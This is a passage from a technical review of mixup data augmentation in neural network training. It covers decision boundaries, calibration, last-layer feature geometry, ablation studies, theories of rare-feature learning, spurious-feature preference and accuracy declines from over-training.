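Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on the half-moons, moved far enough apart for a nearly straight line to separate them. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units and averaged the boundaries over ten runs. The ERM boundary separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position and did not follow their curvature. The mixup boundary was strongly curved at both α = 1 and α = 1024.

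Mixup can make the output smoother between examples and the decision boundary more complicated at the same time. This is compatible with the original argument that mixup favours simple functions, which was about how the output changes between two examples. A function can change steadily along every such segment while its boundary curves. If two classes are curved, the points halfway between them lie on a curve too. Training with ERM does little to move the boundary towards that curve, because the loss is already close to zero once a straight boundary separates the examples with high confidence.

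### How many examples it takes to find the best boundary

In *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, Oh and Yun (2023) made this contrast precise for linear classifiers. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with covariance Σ/κ. A larger κ makes the clouds tighter and the classes easier to separate. The best boundary is perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ, so it depends on the clouds' shape as well as their centres.

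Suppose that μ = (1, 1) and that Σ has variances of 2 and 0.5 along the two axes. The best direction is then (0.5, 2), which gives more weight to the second coordinate because it is less noisy. This direction is 31 degrees from the line between the centres. When the clouds are tight, though, all the training examples are close to the centres, so the maximum-margin direction is close to that line.

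Oh and Yun proved that ERM needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with κ to find the best direction. With fewer examples, the training set is almost certainly separable, and in this example the ERM direction is at least 21 degrees off. For mixup, a number of examples that grows with κ² is enough.

They give two reasons. The first is that blends of opposite classes fall near the boundary, where original examples are scarce. The second is that mixup keeps the weights small, because a blend with a label split evenly between the two classes has a high loss if its score is far from zero in either direction. Under ERM, the optimal weights grow in proportion to κ, so most examples have almost no influence on the loss and the position of the boundary depends on the few that lie near it.

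A better direction may improve accuracy only slightly. In the example above with κ = 2, a classifier using the line between the centres would have an error of 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the best boundary. At κ = 10, the errors would be about 0.003 and 0.00003 per cent. The theorem's advantage for mixup is therefore largest where both methods classify nearly everything correctly, at least on test data from the training distribution.

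The theorem also assumes many more examples than dimensions, whereas the equivalence for Gaussian data assumes the opposite, so the two results don't conflict. In Oh and Yun's simulations with 500 examples, which agreed with their theory, ERM and mixup both found nearly the best direction at κ = 0.5, but only mixup did at κ = 2. Oh and Yun also trained a small ReLU network on two classes with a sine-shaped boundary between them. When the classes were well separated, ERM again found a straight line, and mixup found a wave slightly flatter than the ideal one.

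In this setting, CutMix and similar pasting methods need even fewer examples, because the pasted inputs spread out in directions that the originals hardly cover. But they can converge to the wrong boundary, since for large κ their solution depends only on the centres of the clouds, not on their shape. Oh and Yun point out that this needn't hold for images, where pasting may do little harm or even help.

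On CIFAR-10, the measured distance from an image to a network's decision boundary tended to be largest for mixup, smaller for CutMix and smallest for ERM. These measurements come from a gradient-based attack, which overestimates the distance whenever it misses a closer crossing. A larger typical distance is compatible with mixup's failure under ten-step attacks, because the boundary can be farther from an image and still be within the attacker's reach.

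### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the images it classifies with 70 per cent confidence, for example, it should get about 70 per cent right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and weight the gap in each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|.

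The error is the same whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. ERM networks are usually overconfident, because cross-entropy with one-hot labels keeps decreasing as confidence rises, even after the network has classified every training image correctly.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup usually improved calibration on image and text datasets, including ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 results, in per cent, show how much depends on α:

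| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ERM | 95.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 0.4 | 96.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 95.5 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ERM | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 1 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 79.1 | 6.6 |

At the better settings of α, mixup improves calibration modestly. At α = 1, the setting of the original CIFAR experiments, it made calibration much worse because the networks became underconfident. Thulasidasan and colleagues relate this to manifold intrusion, in which blended images coincide with real ones, but the blended labels are a simpler explanation because they discourage confidence even when no such overlap occurs.

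The improvement in calibration also seems to depend on blending the labels. It disappeared when the researchers blended only the images and gave each blend the one-hot label of its larger contributor.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They measured how often a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. For a network trained on the STL-10 dataset, mixup raised this score from 80.6 to 83.3 per cent on images from unseen ImageNet classes, and from 73.3 to 95.9 per cent on random noise. These results come from only one network and one training set. But noise images don't resemble blends of photographs, so the large gain on noise means mixup affected confidence well away from the region it trains on.

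### When lower confidence helps

In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) explained the effect with a simple model. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, with variance σ² in every direction. The classifier estimates θ by averaging the n training inputs after reversing the sign of those from the class centred at −θ. It then computes its confidence as if this estimate were exact.

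The estimate contains random error, with a squared length of about σ²p/n, which makes it too long on average. The logits are therefore too large, and the classifier is overconfident. For perfect calibration, one would have to multiply them by about

‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + σ²p/n).

With balanced classes and α = 1, mixup multiplies the estimate by about 2/3, the same fraction as in the least-squares formula. This is exactly the right factor if θ has length σ and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. With far more examples than dimensions, the right factor is close to 1, so mixup makes the model underconfident.

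This agrees with the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, who proved that a suitable amount of mixup improves calibration when p is comparable to n, and that any fixed amount worsens it when p is small enough relative to n. In their experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, mixup likewise reduced calibration error more for wider and deeper networks.

In this model, mixup hardly changes the direction of the boundary. It only shrinks the logits, which temperature scaling can also do after training. A fair comparison should therefore apply temperature scaling to the ERM network too.

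Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that mixup networks were usually harder to calibrate after training than ERM networks. They attribute this to the penalty that blended labels put on confidence. The penalty probably reduces the difference in confidence between easy and doubtful images, which dividing all the logits by one number can't restore. Their alternative also trains on blends but lets the network learn from the original one-hot labels. It improved calibration and was more accurate than ordinary mixup.

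The findings from 2019 and 2023 are compatible, because a network can be better calibrated straight after training and still gain less from a correction afterwards. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) notes more generally that temperature scaling can change the ranking of methods. If calibration is the only goal, someone with suitable held-out data may therefore do better with ERM and temperature scaling.

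Recent papers disagree about how useful mixup is for calibration. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) confirms that confidence falls rapidly as α grows, until the network is underconfident. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that methods based on mixup hardly improve calibration because their blends look too little like real images. *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses mixup to calibrate a network that can stop early when one of its intermediate outputs is confident enough. Overconfidence makes such a network stop too soon on images it has misclassified, and mixup reduces this overconfidence without adding computation at test time.

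In 2026, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* compared several methods on test data that differed from the training data. When settings were chosen on clean images, calibration error on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 15.9 per cent for ERM, 14.0 for label smoothing and 10.7 for mixup. Choosing mixup's settings on images with the same corruptions lowered its error to 4.6 per cent. The best amount of blending therefore depends on the test data, which may not be available in advance.

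The same paper tested models that predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The researchers trained them on comparisons of helpfulness and tested them on comparisons of harmlessness. Mixup lowered calibration error from 8.1 to 2.9 per cent. But even mixup models tuned for accuracy on the helpfulness data chose the wrong response 46 per cent of the time. On such a hard task, a model can be well calibrated just by keeping its confidence close to 50 per cent.

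### How blends are arranged in the last layer

A network's confidence depends on its last-layer features, which the final linear classifier turns into logits. Towards the end of ordinary training, the features of each class tend to contract to a single point. These points are equally far from their centre and from each other, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. This pattern is called neural collapse.

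In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) trained a wide residual network and a vision transformer with and without mixup on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then projected the features of three classes at a time onto a plane. With mixup, blends of two images from the same class gathered at that class's corner. Blends from different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most evenly mixed ones near the middle. In networks trained without mixup (ERM), the area between the corners was noisy and had no such structure.

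When Fisher and colleagues trained with squared loss, these blends fell on straight lines between the corners. With cross-entropy they did not, because mixup's targets are linear in the probabilities and not in the logits, which the features determine. For two classes, the required logit difference is 0.85 at λ = 0.7, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so equal steps in λ move the features much further when λ is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. This helps to explain why blends were densest around λ = 0.5. It also means that the features can follow curved paths while the probabilities remain perfectly linear.

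Fisher and colleagues also solved a simplified problem in which training can place each feature freely, subject to a penalty on its length. They assumed that the final classifier has the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, which the classifiers in their experiments approached. In the optimal solution, the features of same-class blends don't depend on λ, and those of other blends are combinations of the two classes' weight vectors. The predicted channels form a hexagon, but the real ones were more elongated on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stretching the predicted channels to resemble the real ones raised the loss only slightly, so the mixup loss seems to loosely constrain the arrangement.

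They used the channels to explain calibration. As λ approaches one half, confidence falls and the features move closer to the boundary between the two classes. Accuracy falls too, because a small disturbance is more likely to push the features across the boundary. This explanation assumes that the features of some test images resemble slightly disturbed features of training blends. That is plausible for an ambiguous image, but the plots show only training data. The explanation also can't account for the underconfidence at large α without a further assumption about where test images fall in the channels.

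If the same-class features collapsed perfectly, the last layer would contain no information about which image of a class the network had received. But Becker and colleagues recovered many random image-specific labels from the final features of mixup networks. The two findings come from different experiments, but both can hold if the collapse is only approximate, because differences too small to notice in a plot may still identify individual images.

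## Whether linear interpolation explains the benefit

The original case for mixup was that it makes a network behave linearly between training examples. On CIFAR-10, mixup loses most of its advantage if training blends the images but not the labels, which seems to support that explanation. But a later experiment showed that the labels don't have to follow the proportions of the blend, so exactly linear targets can't be essential. A rival theory is that blending helps networks learn features that appear in only a few examples, whereas ordinary training would memorise those examples. Its theorems concern small networks on artificial data, and a related theorem shows that mixup can also favour misleading features.

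### Taking mixup apart

Zhang and colleagues compared mixup with partial versions of it, training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method. They used two strengths of weight decay because mixup worked better with the weaker one and ERM with the stronger one. The table gives test errors in per cent, with the best result shown where they tried several amounts of smoothing or noise.

| Training | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
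|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup, random pairs | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixup, each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Blended images, label of the larger contributor | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Blended images, pairs from the same class only | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Label smoothing | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Blended images with label smoothing | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Gaussian noise added to images | 5.53 | 5.04 |
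| Mixup of the last layer's features | 5.39 | 5.15 |

For a fair comparison, each method should use the weight decay that works better for it. Mixup's lead over ERM then shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.94, and blending images without blending labels is no better than ERM (5.17% error against 5.18%). The best partial versions of mixup reach 4.98% error, achieving about a fifth of the full method's gain over ERM.

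Zhang and colleagues took the median error over the last ten epochs and don't mention repeating the runs. Archambault and colleagues trained the same architecture 50 times with ERM and 100 times with mixup, and their margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.12 points between single runs. Two equally good methods could therefore easily differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points in single runs. The gap of 0.74 points between mixup and the best partial versions is too large to be explained by this variation, but the ranking of the partial versions is uncertain.

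Pairs from the same class are informative because their chord is flat. Blending them trains the network to give a constant answer between two cats, which should remove spikes there, yet the error was 5.23 per cent. Most of the benefit must come from pairs of different classes, for which the label has to change along the way. Nearest neighbours also did worse than random pairs. If mixup worked mainly by smoothing the function close to each example, one would expect nearby partners to do at least as well as distant ones. (Neighbours probably share a class more often than random pairs do, which may explain part of the difference.)

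The last row shows that the blends also have to pass through the network to reduce error. In that row, images were blended at a layer followed only by average pooling and a linear classifier, so the method amounts to blending the logits of two ordinary images, as ProbMix does. The error was about the same as for ERM. Blending before the first residual block, so that nearly the whole network processes the blend, gave an error of 4.44 per cent.

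### Labels that don't match the blend

In these experiments, whenever a label included both images' classes, it gave them the same weights as the blend did, so the comparison can't show whether the weights have to match. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023), Difan Zou and colleagues set the label's weights separately from the blend's, giving the first image a share λ of the blend and a weight g in the label. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 in five configurations.

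| Configuration | Share of the first image, λ | Label weight, g | Squared distance from the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | no blends |
| Mixup | random, 0.5 to 1 | λ | 0 |
| Reversed | random, 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 − λ | 0.083 |
| Independent | random, 0.5 to 1 | another random number, 0.5 to 1 | 0.021 |
| Fixed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.010 |

The last column follows from the definitions. It gives the mean squared distance between the chord and the average label, which is in effect the network's target at each point on a segment. With independent weights, for example, the average label assigns 0.75 to the nearer image all along the segment, so it jumps at the midpoint, where the other image becomes the nearer one.

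Zou and colleagues concluded that mixup's gain over ordinary training doesn't require blending inputs and labels with the same weights. Other choices, such as fixed weights or weights drawn independently at random, did about as well as standard mixup or better.

In the reversed configuration, a blend that is 90 per cent cat and 10 per cent dog gets a label of 60 per cent "cat", while a blend that is 60 per cent cat gets 90 per cent. The nearer image always has the larger share of the label, but between the midpoint and each end, that share falls as the image's share of the blend rises. These labels are as far from the linear targets as one-hot labels on blended images are, with a mean squared distance of 0.083 in both cases. If the reversed labels kept most of mixup's gain, as Zou and colleagues' conclusion implies, then distance from a linear target can't explain why one-hot labels did so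 poorly for Zhang and colleagues.

The successful versions all assign part of the label to the second image's class. That part averages a quarter for mixup, reversed and independent weights, and a fifth for fixed weights. One-hot labels assign nothing to the second image's class, and label smoothing spreads part of the label over all the classes. Together, the two studies are compatible with a rule that the label must include both classes in roughly sensible amounts but needn't track λ.

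This combination is tentative because the experiments used different training recipes. Zou and colleagues left out weight decay, random cropping and mirroring, so their baseline had more room for improvement, and a half-point difference between matched and mismatched labels would be easier to overlook. They also did not test one-hot labels on random blends, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the earlier results.

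More precise evidence shows that small mismatches make practically no difference to error. In the version of Untied MixUp that Archambault and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, the label weight follows a curve that differs from λ by at most about 0.06. Over 100 runs each, the error was 4.175 per cent with this version and 4.172 per cent with ordinary mixup. On CIFAR-100, where the curve bends the other way by up to 0.08, the error was 21.86 per cent with Untied MixUp and 21.94 per cent with ordinary mixup.

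The linearity explanation could still hold in a weaker form. A network that can't change quickly will not fit a sawtooth or a step, and may instead learn something close to the best-fitting straight line. For the independent weights, that line runs from 0.125 to 0.875 along the segment, and for the reversed ones from 0.25 to 0.75. Both rise less steeply than the chord. For one-hot labels, the best-fitting line is steeper than the chord and would leave the range from 0 to 1. Mismatched labels might therefore still produce roughly linear networks. Zou and colleagues compared the accuracies of these networks, not how linear they had become, so the experiment shows that linear targets are unnecessary without ruling out that linear behaviour helps.

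### Rare features and memorised noise

Zou and colleagues offered another explanation, based on which features a network learns. Suppose a network has to recognise cows, and most of those in the training set are brown but a few are black. Ordinary augmentations such as mirroring and cropping can't turn a brown cow into a black one, so they don't make black cows any more common.

In their mathematical model, each input consists of several patches, and one contains a feature that identifies the class. This is the class's common feature in most examples and its rare feature in the remaining share ρ. A few other patches contain a faint copy of a common feature from a randomly chosen class, and the rest contain random noise. The network has two layers. Each unit multiplies a patch by its weights w, squares the result and adds it to the score of one class.

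Squaring matters because the gradient of (w·a)² is 2(w·a)a. A unit's response to a pattern a therefore grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate that depends on how many examples contain the pattern and on the pattern's squared length. Zou and colleagues' simulation had 300 examples in two classes, a tenth of them with rare features. On average, 135 examples of a class contained its common feature and 15 contained its rare one. Both features had length 1. A noise patch occurred in only one example, but its squared length was about 45. Multiplying the number of examples by the squared length gives growth rates for common features, noise and rare features in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1.

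Ordinary training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network learns the common features first, and the loss on examples that contain them falls.
2. Most of the remaining loss comes from the rare examples. The network can reduce it by learning the rare feature or by learning the noise in each example.
3. The noise wins. By the time the response to it has grown a thousandfold, the response to the rare feature has grown only tenfold. Once the noise is enough to fit the labels, the gradient fades and the rare feature stays unlearned.
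4. A new black cow has different noise, so nothing the network memorised applies to it. The faint copy of a common feature decides the answer, and half the time it belongs to the wrong class.

Zou and colleagues proved that, with high probability, ordinary training has a test error of at least ρ/2.01 at every step, where ρ is the share of rare examples. Feldman argued that memorising rare examples can help when similar ones appear later, but that doesn't apply if the network has memorised only their noise.

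Mixup changes the third step. Some blends place a common feature v and a rare feature v′ of the same class in the same patch, which becomes λv + (1 − λ)v′. The gradient's component along v′ is then

2(1 − λ)[λ(w·v) + (1 − λ)(w·v′)].

Suppose a unit already responds to the common feature (w·v = 1) but hardly at all to the rare one (w·v′ = 0.001). On an unblended rare example, the gradient's component along v′ is 0.002. On a blend with λ = 0.7 it is 0.42, about 200 times as large. A unit that has learned to recognise brown cows therefore quickly starts to respond to black ones too.

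Early in training, the effects of blends of different classes cancel, so these blends don't teach a unit the wrong association. The network still gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so a blend with a label of 0.7 for "cow" pushes the cow units up by 0.2, and the reverse blend of the same two images, with a label of 0.3, pushes them down by 0.2. Only the effect of pairs from the same class remains. Zou and colleagues proved that the mixup network's test error is close to zero at some point in training. They also concluded that most of the benefit arises early, so mixup could be switched off partway through training.

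In this account, mixup makes the network start learning the rare feature earlier, but doesn't make noise harder to memorise. The network's response to noise initially grows at about the same rate as in ordinary training. This would fit Becker and colleagues' finding that mixup networks retain a lot of information about individual images.

The account also explains why the label weights needn't match the blend. The effects of different classes cancel just as well if the larger contributor gets 0.8 of the label, or all of it, because the reverse blend always has the opposite effect. But by the same reasoning, blending only within a class or keeping one-hot labels should also produce the early boost, and neither helped much in the ablation by Zhang and colleagues. The theorem doesn't cover these two variants, and their later training may differ from mixup's. Still, the coupling of rare and common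 features can't by itself explain why blended labels matter so much on CIFAR-10.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems require the dimension of each patch to grow faster than n⁶, where n is the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, n⁶ is about 10²⁸, but a whole image has only 3,072 dimensions. Zou and colleagues' simulation was also far outside this range, with 2,000 dimensions for 300 examples, where n⁶ is about 7 × 10¹⁴. Networks trained with mixup still learned the rare feature much more than those trained normally, so the effect probably doesn't need so many dimensions.

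A more serious difference may be the noise. In the model, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the network can memorise each example separately. Real images share background details such as grass and sky, so using one image's background to fit its label also affects the predictions for other images, which makes this kind of memorisation harder.

The effect that the theorem guarantees is also much smaller than the measured one. The theorem takes ρ to be proportional to n^(−3/4). For 50,000 examples, and ignoring the unknown constant, that means about 15 rare examples and a guaranteed test error of 0.015 per cent, or one or two images in a test set of 10,000. Mixup corrected about 130 in the ablation at the smaller weight decay. The theory could account for the whole gain only if real data contained many separate rare features, which is plausible, but nobody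 has counted them.

Ordinary training can fail even without the squared responses, which give patterns that start ahead a growing advantage. Oh and Yun (2024) obtained a similar result in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* with a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is always positive and never exceeds 1. Ordinary training of their network still fits rare examples by memorising their noise. Their result also requires many more dimensions than examples, but only somewhat more than n² instead of n⁶.

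Oh and Yun proved that a network trained with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and keeps its label, learns some rare features that ordinary training misses, because Cutout sometimes removes the noise the network would have memorised. With CutMix it learns even rarer ones. So in their model a method can help a network learn rare features without blending two images, though they didn't analyse mixup itself.

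Linearity also appears, in another form, in their analysis of CutMix. The network with the lowest CutMix loss responds almost equally to every patch, whether it contains a common feature, a rare one or noise. If every patch adds the same amount to the score of its own class, the score of a pasted image changes linearly with the number of patches from each original. In this model, the solution that learns all the features is also the one that responds linearly to the proportions.

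Zou and colleagues' last important assumption is that λ is fixed. The mixup loss then evaluates the network at only two points on each segment, so the theorem can't depend on linear behaviour along the whole segment. The fixed λ suits their argument, but it leaves open what random mixing weights add.

### Training only on midpoints

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, studied the extreme case in which λ is always one half, so every blend of two classes has a label split evenly between them. In their model of the data, two equally common features of the same class, such as a cat's face and its tail, compete to be learned, and there is no random noise to memorise.

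In the simplest version, an image contains the first feature with strength β and the second with strength 1 − β, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary training can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by using only the first feature and increasing its weight. This fails on midpoints. If the weight is 20 and training uses the midpoint of a cat with β = 0.8 and a dog with β = 0.3, the scores are 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". Between these two classes, the network then gives "cat" a probability of over 99 per cent, although the label is half and half. If both features have a weight of 20, each class scores 10 whatever the values of β, and the prediction matches the label. With enough examples, equal weights are almost certainly necessary for a linear model to approach the lowest possible loss.

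The main theorems extend this to a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. With ordinary training, the network learns exactly one of the two features for nearly all classes, while with Midpoint Mixup it learns both for every class. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies images correctly when the other feature is missing. As the researchers point out, the result doesn't imply better accuracy on ordinary test data, because one feature is enough to classify every image there. Learning the second helps only if the first is missing or misleading.

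They tested this by giving the images a misleading second feature. To each training image they attached, as extra colour channels, an image from a different class, always the same one for a given class. They scaled the true image by a random factor γ and the attached one by 1 − γ. At test time, the extra channels were blank. A ResNet-18 had these test errors, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

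| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.6 | 27.8 | 69.3 |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 53.4 |

Training on midpoints alone, which leaves the rest of each segment unconstrained, produced nearly all of mixup's gain on CIFAR-100, about 60 per cent of it on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on Fashion-MNIST. The other mixing weights therefore contribute something on the last two datasets, which could come from linearity or simply from more varied blends.

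The two theories describe different failures of ordinary training, only one of which concerns memorisation. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a network that stops after learning one sufficient feature, whereas Zou and colleagues describe one that memorises noise before it learns the rare feature.

### When mixup prefers the wrong feature

*For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) uses the same kind of analysis to raise a concern about mixup. It considers linear classifiers and two classes, with one feature that is nearly constant within each class and another that varies more but separates the classes more widely. The paper proves that mixup and label smoothing rely almost entirely on the steadier feature. ERM with weight decay gives at least half of its squared weight to the more widely separated one.

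Soft labels cause this preference. With one-hot labels, variation within a class adds little to the loss once all the scores are large. With a smoothed or blended label, the loss is lowest at a particular score, so the classifier does best by using whatever keeps its output constant within each class.

Chidambaram and Ge demonstrated this on pairs of classes from CIFAR. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and they left the test images unchanged. At α = 1, a weight of 35 on that pixel gives every training image the best score for mixup, about 3.5, with no variation between images. Weight decay penalises such a large weight, so it favours using the rest of the image. As predicted, mixup had a high test error for all values of α up to 8, as did label smoothing at every setting, while weight decay lowered the error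 considerably. A small ReLU network behaved the same way on handwritten digits with faint background colours that matched the digit in training but not in the test set. These experiments varied mixup and weight decay separately, whereas most training recipes combine them.

This is consistent with the more favourable theorems. In Zou and colleagues' model, the rare feature is identical wherever it occurs, while the noise competing with it varies. In the midpoint model, the two features vary in opposite ways, so using both cancels the variation. In all three cases, mixup favours the steadiest output. That improves generalisation if the steady features are the meaningful ones, but harms it if they are a background or a marked pixel.

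A preference for steady output can't fully explain mixup's accuracy, though, because label smoothing also encourages steady output but is less accurate. With each method at its better weight decay on CIFAR-10, label smoothing had an error of 5.02 per cent and mixup had 4.24 per cent.

### Evidence from more realistic data

Chidambaram and colleagues called the feature theory tricky to verify directly on real images, because someone would first have to define which features the images contain. Datasets with labelled subgroups offer a partial substitute. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) used several of them, including Waterbirds, which shows two types of bird on two types of background. In the training set, each type of bird usually appears on its own type of background, and the test set reverses this. Accuracy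 on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was lower with ordinary mixup than with ERM.

The Waterbirds result counts against any general claim that mixup protects rare groups. It is weaker evidence against Zou and colleagues, because the difficulty in Waterbirds is that models rely on a misleading common feature, not that they fail to learn a rare one. Chidambaram and Ge's warning fits the result better. Mixup was slightly worse than ERM on yearbook portraits from later periods than the training data, and clearly better than ERM at classifying preprints by subject from their titles.

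Teney and colleagues also identified a cause of improvement unrelated to blending. Some versions of mixup pair only images of different classes or from different sources, which changes how often training uses each kind of image. With two classes, pairing only across classes makes both equally frequent, even if one is rare in the dataset. When they put the selected pairs into the batch without blending them, they often saw the same improvement. On Waterbirds, this resampling accounted for all of the best version's advantage. Resampling can't explain mixup's gain in the CIFAR-10 ablation, where the classes are balanced and the pairs are random, but on unbalanced data its effect could easily be mistaken for better learning of rare features.

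Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the rare-feature theory in a large network, even in 2025 or 2026. Diaz-Rodriguez proposed measuring logits and memorised labels, but those measurements concern the linearity explanation.

Applying these measurements to Zou and colleagues' five configurations would be a good way to compare the theories. Linear behaviour could still explain the accuracy of the networks with reversed or independent labels if they were about as linear as the mixup network, but not if they were clearly less linear and equally accurate. The same networks could also learn from a dataset in which a known feature identifies a class in only a few images. Blanking out that feature in new images would then show whether a network had learned to use it, and blanking out the backgrounds of the training images would show whether it had memorised the backgrounds instead.

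## Overfitting to the mixed examples in long training

If mixup helps mostly early in training, as the feature-learning theory predicts, continuing it for much longer may do harm. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, a mixup network's test accuracy starts to fall after about 200 epochs, while an ERM network's does not. One explanation is that blending creates wrong labels, which the network fits once it has learned the real pattern. Some experiments support this indirectly, but the mathematical model behind it may not apply to deep networks. Longer mixup training did help on ImageNet, where the runs probably ended well before any decline.

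### Where blended labels are wrong

Mixup labels a blend of two examples as if the right label changed linearly between them. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.7 and class B above it, and the training points are at 0 and 1. At x = 0.6 the right label is A, but the blended label is 40 per cent A and 60 per cent B. The blended label favours the wrong class everywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, so a network that fitted the blended labels exactly would misclassify every input in that range.

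In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu and colleagues treat this mismatch as label noise. Let fⱼ(x) be the true probability of class j at x. For a blend x̃ of x and x′, draw one label from the true probabilities at x̃ and another from the blended label. The two differ with probability at least

½ · maxⱼ |fⱼ(x̃) − [λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′)]|.

At x = 0.6 in the example, the bound is 0.3 and the actual probability is 0.6. When λ is uniform, labels drawn from the blended labels are wrong 29 per cent of the time on average. This label noise disappears only if every class probability is linear along the segment.

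The published theorem swaps λ and 1 − λ. It also compares the most probable class under each distribution, whereas the proof works for labels drawn at random. As stated, the theorem can fail. If the true probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent and the blended ones are 60 and 40, the most probable class is the same in both, yet the bound is 0.15.

A blend of two photographs may not have a true label. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) asked people to label mixed images. They often gave some probability to classes that neither original belonged to, so mixup's two-class labels don't consistently match what people perceive. Manifold intrusion is the extreme case, in which the blend belongs to a third class.

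### The lowest possible mixup loss

To find the lowest possible mixup loss, we can split the cross-entropy between a label y and a prediction p into two parts:

−Σ y_c log p_c = KL(y‖p) + H(y).

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction equals the label and positive otherwise. The second is the entropy of the label, which training can't change. For a blend of two classes it is

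H(y) = −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ).

At α = 1, λ is uniform. The integral of −λ log λ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, and the other term contributes the same amount, so the average entropy is 1/2. With C equally common classes, a random pair comes from a single class with probability 1/C, and its label then has no entropy. The lowest possible loss is therefore

½ · (1 − 1/C) = (C − 1)/(2C),

which is 0.25 for two classes, 0.45 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred. It also depends on α. For ten classes it is about 0.20 at α = 0.2 and 0.62 at α = 32.

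A network reaches this minimum loss only by reproducing every blended label, including the wrong ones. Once it has learned the real pattern, a further fall in the mixup loss may therefore mean that it is fitting the wrong labels more closely.

### Runs of up to 1,600 epochs

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, without random cropping or mirroring. They made ten runs for each training length and recorded the test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest training loss, so that they measured the network when it best fit its training targets.

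With mixup on the full dataset, test accuracy fell steadily after about 200 epochs, although the training loss kept decreasing. ERM's test accuracy did not decline, but mixup's lead was large enough that it still outperformed ERM until about epoch 400. Mixup's accuracy also declined with a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and with squared loss. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, mixup networks declined, but so did ERM networks trained on the full dataset.

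The decline began earlier with less data. When networks were trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for up to 7,000 epochs, using both cropping and mirroring delayed the decline a great deal, but the test error was still U-shaped. Liu and colleagues suggest that augmentation acts like extra clean data. They didn't report such long runs with augmentation on the full datasets, so these experiments don't show that an ordinary CIFAR recipe of 200 epochs is too long.

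When the mixup loss had only a tenth of the weight of the ordinary loss on unblended images, adding the ordinary loss also delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With twice the weight on the mixup loss, the network behaved almost like one trained on mixup alone.

The harm also depended on the test images. With longer training, accuracy fell on two newly collected CIFAR-10 test sets, as it had on the standard one, but kept improving on images with strong artificial noise.

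Liu and colleagues also plotted the ordinary training loss around the weights produced by mixup training. Longer training led to sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raised the loss more. Sharp minima often go with poor generalisation, but the continued improvement on noisy images shows that sharpness can't predict performance on every kind of test data.

The size of the gradient also differed. Under ERM it fell to zero because the network had fitted its training data, while under mixup it grew and then levelled off at a high value. Other researchers had seen a similar rise in ERM networks that were memorising random labels, and Liu and colleagues interpret the rise under mixup the same way. There are far more pairs of images than weights in the network, so it may never finish fitting the blends. The large gradient confirms that the network was still some way from matching its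 targets, but it doesn't show that the remaining targets were wrong.

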